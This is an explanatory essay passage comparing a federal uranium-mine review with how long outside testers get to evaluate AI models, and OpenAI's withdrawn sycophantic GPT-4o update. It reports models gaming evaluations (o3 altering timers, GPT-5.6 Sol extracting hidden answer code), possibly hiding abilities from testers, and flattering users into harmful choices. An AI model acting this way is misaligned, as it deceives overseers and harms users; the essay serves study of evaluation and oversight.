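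The Bureau approved essentially the mine Anfield proposed, with added conditions. Many repeat what the company already had to do under mine safety rules or its state permits. Others look like the work of particular specialists. Anfield must drill at least two more monitoring wells near the Wood deposit, sample the existing wells every month and photograph the springs twice a year. It can't use crested wheatgrass or yellow sweet clover to replant its topsoil piles.

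These conditions are the main evidence of staff influence under the short procedure, but they are limited evidence because an assessment records only the requests that succeeded. If the hydrologist asked for a pump test before approval and her managers refused, the published document would not show it. She may equally have thought that monitoring was enough.

The Bureau compared only two alternatives, approving the plan and rejecting it, which left its staff few options. It acknowledged that approval with extra conditions could have been a separate alternative, but it added the conditions to Anfield's proposal instead. It did not analyse the obvious middle course of approving the old Velvet workings and postponing Wood until the water there had been studied.

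The district manager signed the decision, and Adam Suess, the acting assistant secretary, gave the final approval. Suess had also signed the emergency procedures in April and accepted Anfield's request on 12 May. His approval ruled out an appeal within the department, so anyone who objected had to go to federal court.

### After the approval

In the Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Approves Utah Uranium-Vanadium Mine to Strengthen U.S. Mineral Security*, Secretary Doug Burgum called the approval "a turning point", but developing the mine took longer. Anfield Energy (2026) reported in June that Utah's mining regulator had approved the mine on 7 October 2025 and that the company had broken ground in November. The company still expected to produce ore by the end of 2026.

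In late August 2026, fifteen months after the federal approval, Anfield Energy (2026) announced the first underground blast in nearly forty years. Lacostales (2026), in *Anfield Energy Conducts First Velvet-Wood Underground Blast in Roughly Four Decades*, points out that this was development work, not the start of mining. Before it could pump out the old workings, the company had to finish its water treatment plant and test it for 60 days. It expected the pumping to take another two to three months, so producing ore by the end of the year looks optimistic. Anfield also needed somewhere to process the ore, and Tomesco (2026), in *SW US*, reported that it was seeking at least $50 million to reopen its mill.

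The state's approval came 137 days after Interior's. If Utah had been willing to continue its own review during the Bureau's, the Bureau could have taken until October without delaying the mine. Anfield partly credits the federal approval for what followed, so perhaps Utah would have waited for it. A review that took the full year NEPA allows for an assessment would probably have delayed the mine by several months.

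### The two-year deadline and the Supreme Court

When Congress amended NEPA in 2023, it gave agencies one year to finish an assessment and two years to finish an EIS. Interior's emergency limits are about one twenty-sixth as long. An agency can extend the statutory deadlines. If it misses one, the company behind the project can take it to court, as the Congressional Research Service explains.

Companies now have some of the leverage that conservation groups had at New Melones, because a manager can tell staff that taking too long might lead to a lawsuit.

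Agencies have so far missed the two-year deadline for most EISs. *Permitting Speeds Up, but 61% of Reviews Are Still Late*, a summary of federal figures by the conservative climate group C3, reports that 39% of EISs completed since the law passed were finished within two years, up from 29% before. Nearly a quarter of the recent ones took more than five years, so they must have begun before the deadline existed.

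The Supreme Court made short reviews easier to defend in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, which it decided on 29 May 2025, six days after the Velvet-Wood approval. Opponents of a railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin argued that the agency should have studied the extra drilling and refining the line would encourage. The Court told judges to defer to agencies and to ask only whether an agency had reasonably analysed the effects of the "project at hand".

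This probably affects environmental staff in two opposite ways. Officers have less reason to "bulletproof" a document against every possible objection, which could leave specialists more time for the questions that matter. But when specialists warn that a judge will find a gap in the analysis, the warning carries less weight. The ruling leaves open other questions about the emergency procedures, such as whether the country's energy supply is the kind of emergency the regulations were meant to cover.

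### The case for short limits

Delay costs money, as it did at New Melones, and sometimes more than money. Interior's argument at Velvet-Wood was about security, since American nuclear plants imported 99% of their uranium concentrate in 2023. Environmentalists have their own reasons to dislike delay. If a geothermal plant waits two years for a permit, other plants may burn gas in its place. (Leaving out wind and solar makes Interior's version of the argument less convincing.)

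Long reviews can also include much idle time. The emergency clock for an assessment starts only when the company submits a complete application, so the agency doesn't lose days waiting for replies to its letters.

A short limit can also get staff to concentrate on one project. For the Velvet-Wood mine, staff visited the site three days after their briefing, and 18 people with different skills worked on the review in the same few weeks. In a slow review, a specialist may have nobody to talk to about a problem that involves both water and wildlife, because her colleague finished his part the year before.

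The procedure might even make it easier to ask for a fuller study. Normally, a biologist who says a project needs an EIS rather than an assessment may add a year or more to the review, and her managers will resist. Under the emergency limits, she would add about four weeks. But the instruction to write the finding of no significant impact alongside the assessment suggests the department doesn't expect many such requests.

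### The case against

Some facts take longer than 28 days to collect. A biologist can't count nesting birds in November, or find out in one month whether a spring dries up in August. At Velvet-Wood, the consultant's survey and the state permits partly made up for this, but a new mine at an unstudied site would have no such records. For the Alaska pipeline, Lachenbruch's calculations alone took about six months.

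The company could do this work before it applies, and Anfield did some of it. But the company chooses what to measure, and by the time the agency's hydrologist reads the application and notices that there was no pump test, she has two weeks left.

Without a draft, the staff also lose the help of outsiders like the cave enthusiasts at New Melones. Ten days might be long enough for such a group to comment if it was already watching the right website, but there was no comment period at Velvet-Wood.

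Short limits are harder on an agency with few specialists. If a field office's only hydrologist is on leave, the office can wait for her during a two-year review but not during a two-week one. When 18 people work only on a uranium mine's review, their other projects are delayed. If every energy company in the district asks for the emergency procedure, the staff can't give them all priority.

Finally, a single deadline for the whole decision rushes even the parts that could wait. At Velvet-Wood, Anfield needed early permission to build roads and reopen the tunnel, but fifteen months later it still wasn't ready to pump water out of the mine. Interior could have approved the surface work in May 2025 and withheld permission to pump until somebody had tested the groundwater. That would have given the hydrologist more than a year and might not have delayed the company at all.

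## How long safety testers had, from GPT-4 to the models of 2026

The Interior Department's specialists had at least 25 days to examine the Velvet-Wood uranium mine. Outside evaluators of AI models rarely get that long. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In May 2024, it ran its main tests for catastrophic risk on GPT-4o in one week, and in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers of its o3 model had only days.

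All three figures come at least partly from anonymous sources. They also measure different things, so the fall from months to days is probably less steep than it looks.

### OpenAI's record from GPT-4 to o3

The six-month figure for GPT-4 comes from a Financial Times report, summarised in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. It roughly matches OpenAI's own account. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen's list of published access periods, says OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before the launch. Six months is the length of the whole testing phase. OpenAI did not state how long each expert had access, and any one of them may have had much less time.

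In July 2024, The Washington Post cited three people familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressured to rush a new set of tests so that the company could launch GPT-4o in May. OpenAI had designed the tests to catch catastrophic risks, such as help with building biological weapons. A representative of the preparedness team, which was responsible for the tests, confirmed that they took one week. He thought this was enough but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed". OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that the company "didn't cut corners" and had committed to allowing more time in future.

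The one-week figure is fairly reliable, because the critics and the team's representative agree on it, but it covers only the preparedness tests. Outside red teamers, who try to make a model misbehave, had been working on earlier snapshots of GPT-4o since early March, about ten weeks before the launch.

Eight people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that staff and outside groups got just days to evaluate o3, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). OpenAI launched o3 five days after the article appeared. In the model's system card, OpenAI (2025) reported that METR, a research nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, worked on o3 and the smaller o4-mini for 15 days. METR's own count was three weeks. The Financial Times's sources and the system card could both be right if METR got more time than other testers.

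OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. A former technical employee had criticised the company for testing checkpoints instead of finished models, and OpenAI answered that the two were nearly identical. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

This is a reasonable defence of the tests that OpenAI already knew how to run, but it is weaker for dangers that nobody has thought of yet. According to Windows Central, someone familiar with the testing of GPT-4 said that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months in. A tester who had only a week would have missed them.

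That is one anonymous person's recollection, and it leaves out what the capabilities were and why they took so long to find. In 2022 testers probably had to invent many of their methods as they went. Testers might now find a similar danger on the first day because they know to look for it.

### Which tests need calendar time

A company can speed up some tests by using more computers. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards on many subjects. One processor would need about 80 years, but 10,000 processors could do it in three days. Other tests depend on people or on steps that have to happen in order.

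Fine-tuning is one of these. A model that refuses to discuss dangerous viruses may still contain a lot of information about them. To check, testers can train it further on material about the subject, which makes it more likely to help and sometimes better at it. This involves assembling the data, running the training, testing the result and often trying again. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. In its safety report on o3-mini, for example, OpenAI gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models.

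Testers can get some of the same information faster if the developer gives them a "railfree" version, without the usual safeguards or the training to refuse. *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes how SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, asked GPT-5.6 Sol to design genetic sequences that would evade DNA sellers' screening tools. The version that OpenAI planned to launch refused. The railfree version reliably found a method that worked against one commercial screening program, although a criminal would find it inconvenient to carry out. SecureBio might have needed weeks of fine-tuning to learn this from the launch version, if OpenAI had allowed it at all.

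Red-teaming by experts is slow because there are few virologists and each can hold only so many conversations in a day. Conversations matter because a model may refuse a request at first and then comply after several follow-up questions. Anthropic made this point in a November 2026 paper, which Kumari summarises in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. An AI model can play the user in thousands of these conversations, and another can grade them. But someone still has to check the graders, because Anthropic cautions that an automated grader may pass an answer that includes a warning even if it also includes the dangerous information.

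Human trials take longer still. Researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model, so they have to find and schedule participants. If the task is laboratory work, they also have to wait for cells to grow, whatever the launch date. OpenAI's preparedness team partly dealt with this for GPT-4o by doing practice runs for a few weeks before the launch and lining up human evaluators in several cities. Much of the work for the one week of tests was therefore done before that week began. This approach works well if the team already knows which tests it wants, but it leaves little time to investigate unexpected results.

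Testers also need time to repeat tests when the behaviour they are looking for is rare. If a model cheats in a fraction p of its attempts, the chance of seeing it cheat at least once in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. METR found that o3 cheated in roughly 1% of all its attempts. At that rate, a tester would have only a 21% chance of seeing any cheating in 24 attempts, and would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance. The rate varied a lot between tasks. When the task was to make a piece of code run faster, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts, for example by changing the timer.

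A tester with enough computers can run 300 attempts at once, but people have to read the suspicious ones. When METR tested a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an automatic monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating. Staff reviewed the 27 by hand and concluded that 14 were actual cheating.

Fast tests also stop being useful once models score near the top of them. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous ability had reached this point by the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. As METR noted in a review, the company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge that the model couldn't automate its researchers' work. A survey is quick, but writing harder tests takes a long time.

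*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that in one to three weeks, outside evaluators can use existing tests and basic prompting to find obvious problems. They usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones, build software to help the model with a long task, or rerun the tests that failed. According to the paper, a longer window lets them do these things and repeat their measurements, so they are less likely to miss a dangerous ability or to overstate one.

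This comparison assumes a fixed number of evaluators, so a longer window also means more hours of expert work. A company could get some of the benefit by paying for more people during a short window, but a larger team can't do much to speed up a test whose steps must be done in order. Charnock and colleagues also point out that a longer window gives the developer more time to change the model after handing it over.

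### Access periods in 2025 and 2026

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days (four weeks) as appropriate for most evaluations. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, describes the same period as "often necessary" for substantially new systems.

The table gives the access periods for six models and the limits that the testers reported. The entries for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rely on a list that miclchen compiled with the help of an AI model and spot-checked, so they are a little less certain than those from the evaluators' own reports.

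| Model | Tester | Time for testing | Version tested | Limits on the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | earlier checkpoints | might not detect a model hiding its abilities |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | three weeks | pre-release access from four weeks before launch | method needs considerable work for more capable models |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | two weeks | an early checkpoint, then the final one | no exact comparison of different agent software |
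| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | under 12 days | two checkpoints | no time to develop the experiments it wanted; no formal assessment |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | not stated | final checkpoint and railfree version | no robust measurement of ability |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | SecureBio | four business days | pre-release model | reduced the scope of its assessment |

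Several other testing periods lasted about a week. METR had seven days with a checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 for eight days. The UK AI Security Institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before its launch, on what Anthropic called "fairly short notice". It spent eight days on Claude Opus 4.5 but three working days on Opus 4.6.

These periods fluctuated rather than declining steadily. METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, seven days with GPT-4.5, three weeks with GPT-5 and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The six months for GPT-4 look more like an exception than the start of a trend, although the list includes only disclosed periods, which may not be typical.

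GPT-5 comes closest to the recommended four weeks. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, and OpenAI launched the model on 7 August. That gave METR 20 business days, from 10 July through 6 August. METR shared its preliminary results on 1 August, so it had finished most of the work in 17 business days. OpenAI then had six days to read the results before the launch.

METR used its time on GPT-5 for more than standard tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an AI review of the model's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR also sent OpenAI a checklist of questions whose answers would show whether the test results could be misleading. These methods depended on what OpenAI agreed to share as well as on how long METR had.

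### Two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR published a log of its two weeks of work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025. The next day it got access to the model's reasoning and sent OpenAI its checklist. A new checkpoint arrived on 7 November, and OpenAI answered the most critical questions on 10 November.

On 11 November, a week after the work began, OpenAI told METR that the checkpoint of 7 November was the final version. The next day, it warned that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later, on 14 November. The measurements in METR's published report all date from after the warning, except for results it labelled as coming from the early checkpoint.

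Two weeks of access therefore gave METR only a few days to make the measurements that counted. Before then, METR could set up its tests and learn how the model behaved, as OpenAI's staff had done in their practice runs for GPT-4o. An access period, like the time taken to complete an impact statement, can include a lot of waiting and repeated work.

METR still firmly concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on GPT-5. It also reported that it had not assessed the model's alignment or the risk of misuse. It had decided against assessing whether the model might sabotage work inside OpenAI, partly because that could require much closer cooperation with the company.

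The log also shows that a short review can depend heavily on the developer's word. For example, METR accepted without independent verification OpenAI's statements that it had not trained the model to hide its reasoning and knew of no evidence against METR's main results. A Bureau of Land Management hydrologist who relies on a mining company's survey has a similar problem, though she can visit the springs herself.

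### What more time would not have solved

METR's main problem in testing GPT-5.6 Sol was probably the model's cheating, not the length of the window. METR wanted to estimate Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

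The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating. The time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR (2026) did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It judged from other test scores and the general trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

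More time might have helped a little, by letting METR try other instructions and task wordings, which it thought could affect how often a model cheated. But more time would not have removed its larger worry. If a later model misbehaves less often, its developer may have fixed the problem, or training may have taught the model to avoid detection. METR said that evaluators could not tell which had happened through ordinary testing before release, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

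The same was true of o3. METR saw no sign that the model was deliberately hiding its abilities, but o3's outputs might not have revealed it if it was. METR thought that evaluators would need to test models during development as well as afterwards. An evaluator who joins after training is somewhat like the biologists who reviewed New Melones after Congress had set the size of the reservoir, although a developer can still retrain a model much more easily than a dam can be shrunk.

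Evaluators have little power to demand more time or better access. SecureBio agreed to five business days for GPT-6 Astra but received four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Even five days is only a quarter of the time AEF-1 describes as often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator can refuse poor terms, but the company may then launch without that evaluator's tests.

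Evaluators can at least disclose the terms they work under. SecureBio's policy is to disclose how long it had access and state whether that was enough. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR says that OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

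Nearly all of these periods are for outside testers. Safety staff inside a company can usually see a model earlier, and they may have worked on it for months before METR gets a checkpoint. Reports of short internal tests, such as the week for GPT-4o and the days for o3, may leave out earlier work. The GPT-4o team, for example, had already tested an earlier version of the model. The outside periods therefore can't be used to estimate how long the company's own staff had, but they do show how long independent testers had.

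### When the launch date comes first

OpenAI's leaders set the launch date for GPT-4o before its preparedness tests began. The company had also invited employees to a launch party. One person told the Post that OpenAI planned the party before it knew whether the model was safe.

A fixed launch date changes what safety staff have to prove. Suppose a tester gets an unclear result and wants another two weeks. If the company has not chosen a date, her managers can wait for a better answer. If the launch is on Monday, they have to postpone it for a danger she can't yet demonstrate, after other teams have prepared announcements and made promises to customers. An unclear result then counts in effect as a pass, because she would need clear evidence of danger to stop the launch, from tests that fit into the time available.

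OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group receives the test scores and advises the leadership. It learned in advance that the date would also limit its time to analyse the scores.

OpenAI took one sensible precaution. In April the preparedness representative discussed the tight schedule with company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. They agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This made a clear objection much easier to accept, since the company could reject the new version and keep its launch date. The Corps of Engineers had no comparable fallback for the New Melones dam. However, the plan didn't give testers more time if they needed it.

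Nobody has reported that the tests found anything alarming, and the employees who complained about the rush had expected the model to pass. The episode is good evidence that staff had little time and disliked being rushed, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would have ignored a serious warning.

Claude Opus 4.6 is a clearer example of a model launched before a reviewer was ready. Apollo Research received a first checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. It expected the experiments it wanted to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. Apollo hadn't objected to the release, but it also hadn't reached a conclusion that could have supported an objection. At New Melones, by contrast, Colonel Donovan delayed the bidding until his staff had finished the impact statement.

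Tests in the last weeks before launch also come too late to affect a company's decision to use a model internally, and METR points out that the risks it studies can arise during internal use. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that can block internal use.

### Reports that appear after the launch

When a system card is published on launch day, outside readers cannot comment before the release decision, and some evaluators' reports appear even later. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's evaluations with their dates. The report on GPT-4o is dated 7 August 2024, 86 days after the model's launch. The report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, is dated 4 April.

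A company can read an evaluator's draft before the launch and act on it, as OpenAI had the chance to do with GPT-5, so a late report doesn't prove that the tests were late. But late publication weakens safety staff inside the company. Planners at New Melones could warn their superiors about the Sierra Club's objections, but an AI tester can't point to similar outside objections if the public hasn't yet seen the results.

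Evaluators who test a model only after its full launch have no time to review it before that decision, but a staged launch gives them some. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited group of organisations on 26 June 2026 and launched GPT-5.6 more widely on 9 July. SecureBio tested Sol's biological safeguards only after the limited release. The model and its filters refused 66% of high-risk requests, while the best systems refuse more than 90%. The result came too late for the first customers, but if OpenAI had it before 9 July, it could have strengthened the filters before most people got access.

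GPT-4o's red teamers kept testing until late June 2024, more than six weeks after the launch, but OpenAI had held back some features for further safety work. The new voice functions were not due until the autumn, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. Although the red teamers could no longer affect the decision to launch the text model, they still had months to influence the voice release.

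## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

OpenAI made about five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its rushed launch in May 2024. The April 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Some staff who tried the update before its release had enough time to sense that something was wrong, but OpenAI released it anyway.

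### From launch to withdrawal

OpenAI started rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the company had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users complained almost immediately that ChatGPT had become absurdly flattering. One user jokingly asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

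Staff monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model wasn't behaving as they had intended. Late that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, which quickly removed much of the problem. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version. This took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

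OpenAI gave its first explanation on 29 April, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a fuller one on 2 May, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy in an AI model is the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Users had the update for roughly three to five days, depending on when they received and lost it.

### Where the flattery came from

OpenAI shapes how a model answers by giving it prompts, scoring its responses with several "reward signals", and adjusting the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct, and another whether it is safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it newer data.

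Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer two points above a flattering one, while thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users score the flattering answer three points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the ratings have 20%, the honest answer wins by 1.6 points to 0.6. If the main signal's weight falls below 60%, the flattering answer wins, even though neither signal has changed.

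### What the tests and the testers found

Before an update, OpenAI runs automated tests of the model's personality and of skills such as mathematics and coding. It also runs safety tests, and in 2025 the ones that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Experienced staff chat with each new version to see how it feels, which they call a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one, which is known as A/B testing.

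The April update's automated test results generally looked good, but no launch test measured sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Some of the company's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

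The user trials looked good too. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that OpenAI chose among many versions by running A/B tests on the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. Users preferred the responses of a version that staff called HH and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily. People may well like a chatbot that flatters them and come back to it more often, so the trials were unlikely to expose the problem.

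HH did less well in the vibe check. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought it felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Three employees told the Times that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. According to OpenAI, however, some testers thought the behaviour felt slightly off and some worried about tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing.

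Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion on Slack was never included in the formal test results. But OpenAI had an interest in remembering the warning as vague, and employees who spoke after the update failed had some reason to remember it as clear.

### Why the testers did not prevail

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. Who gave the final approval is less clear, because OpenAI says in its accounts only that "we" decided. In Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), four former US government technologists list this among the questions still to be answered.

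The update had good test results, but a few experts were uneasy about it. OpenAI released it anyway because the users in the trial had liked it. A week later, the company admitted that releasing it had been the wrong call.

OpenAI's decision to release the update despite its testers' doubts was probably less foolish than it looks now. Testers may find something slightly off in most updates, and OpenAI hasn't said how often their earlier doubts turned out to be groundless. If they had objected to every update, a sensible manager would have learned to discount them. But OpenAI could have waited a week to find out what they had noticed, and it didn't explain in either of its accounts why the update couldn't wait.

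Seven weeks before the update, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticised a new OpenAI statement on safety, arguing that it favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). He was writing about AI safety in general, but the testers faced much the same difficulty, because they had only a feeling about the model to set against the numbers in favour of launching it.

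A longer review alone would not have solved this, because another month of A/B tests would probably have just collected more thumbs-up ratings. It would have helped if someone had used the time to measure what made the testers uneasy, for example by giving HH and the previous version a few hundred terrible business plans and counting how many each endorsed.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat bad behaviour by a model, including problems with its personality, as a reason to block a launch. This would apply even if the only evidence was the testers' judgement and the A/B tests looked good. Under that rule, the testers could have won in April. The company also said that it would:

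- test for sycophancy before launches and improve its other automated tests and user trials
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- sometimes add an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model before its launch
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

In its first account, it had also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and let them choose among several personalities.

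There is good evidence that OpenAI started measuring sycophancy. In late July 2025, Georgetown Law complained that the company had still not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for anyone outside to verify them. Eight days later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported sycophancy scores for the new models, which the company had also trained to flatter less.

| Model | Sycophancy score on fixed test conversations (lower is better) |
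|---|---|
| Latest version of GPT-4o | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, fast version | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 0.040 |

In early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common with the fast version of GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If it graded its tests on fixed conversations in the same way, the model may partly have learned to score well on them, so the trials with real users are more convincing. In October 2025, Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

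That month OpenAI also published an *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* with new tests, including one for emotional reliance. By late 2025 users could choose a personality such as "candid" or "quirky".

It is harder to check whether testers can now block a launch, because the public may never hear of an update they stop because it feels wrong. The commercial pressure didn't go away. In October 2025 Turley told employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A tester who dislikes a flattering model may still be arguing against the version that best meets such a goal.

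### Harm while the update was live

OpenAI acknowledged that the update flattered people and could also validate their doubts, fuel anger, encourage impulsive actions and reinforce negative emotions. Georgetown Law collected users' reports from the time. In one, ChatGPT endorsed a decision to stop taking medication. In another, it insisted after an hour of conversation that the user was a divine messenger.

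Some of the people who posted such conversations were testing the model. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which it supplied. The exchange is good evidence of how the model might have answered someone who really had an eating disorder, but it doesn't show that anyone was harmed.

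Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. They didn't link these cases to the days when the April update was live, and troubling conversations had begun earlier. In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders were receiving strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did. There is no reliable count of the people harmed by the update itself.

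OpenAI would have had difficulty estimating how many people the update had harmed, because at the time it wasn't searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If the update had led one in a million of them to do something dangerous, that would have been 500 people, and their conversations would hardly have affected the average ratings.

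### The argument for frequent releases

OpenAI had set out its case for releasing models often in *How we think about safety and alignment*, the statement that Brundage criticised. The company once expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at all mental work, to arrive in a sudden leap. Developers would then have little chance to practise and should treat each system with great caution. For this reason, OpenAI initially decided not to release GPT-2, an early language model.

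OpenAI now expects a series of systems, each more useful than the last. Developers can then learn how to make the next system safe by watching people use the current one. They will discover problems that no laboratory test anticipated, and society will have time to adjust to each step. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Altman made a similar argument in a 2026 statement of principles, which TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* quotes in its title.

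The argument should also appeal to safety staff, because losing a dispute matters less when the next release is weeks away. The testers lost in April 2025, but on 7 August, 104 days after the rollout finished, OpenAI launched a model that it had trained to flatter less. By contrast, wildlife officials at the New Melones Dam waited about ten years for the Corps of Engineers to take up some of their requests.

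A second dispute at OpenAI is less encouraging. A study by its safety researchers and MIT found that the heaviest users of ChatGPT had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The researchers considered nudging people to take a break during very long sessions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The idea lapsed until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. ChatGPT now encourages breaks, but some of the harm the researchers had hoped to prevent had already happened by the time the idea was revived.

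In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky (2024) applies similar reasoning to the safety rules themselves. Nuclear regulators can quantify the risks from a known set of accidents, but nobody has comparable data on what future AI systems might do. Mature risk management could take decades to develop, so he wants companies to publish rough "if-then commitments" early, try them out and revise them. One such commitment might be that if a model can automate certain cyberattacks, the company will add certain protections before releasing it.

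OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had described their first frameworks as preliminary. Karnofsky thinks critics should focus less on the frameworks' lack of rigour and more on whether companies keep improving them. He concedes that companies had published few revisions by December 2024, and that many companies had published no commitments. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

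His essay gives only limited support to short model reviews, because a company can publish a rough safety rule early and still test each model for months. He also warns that governments can't easily copy the method, since every change to a law means another political fight and an agency's powers are hard to take away. His case for early release is therefore strongest for rules that are easy to revise.

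### Mistakes that a company cannot withdraw

Quick correction works if people notice the harm, the harm stays small in the meantime, and withdrawing the product undoes most of it. The April update, HH, is a favourable example of quick correction because its flattery was blatant. The version that OpenAI restored, which staff called GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding. It withdrew HH in less than a week, but didn't release a less validating default model until August.

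The update also reached ordinary users quickly. OpenAI had expected it to be fairly subtle, and each of its parts had passed its own tests, but together they changed the personality of a product that hundreds of millions of people used.

If a faulty model harms a fraction h of its N users each day, and the company takes d days to notice and r days to withdraw it, the number of cases of harm is roughly hN(d + r). In April 2025, d was about three and r about one. A company can keep N small by starting with a few users, and d small by monitoring them closely. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI defends iterative deployment in more guarded terms, with limited access at first, close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back. Even this version of the argument fits HH poorly, because OpenAI did start with a small group of users but measured the wrong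 thing.

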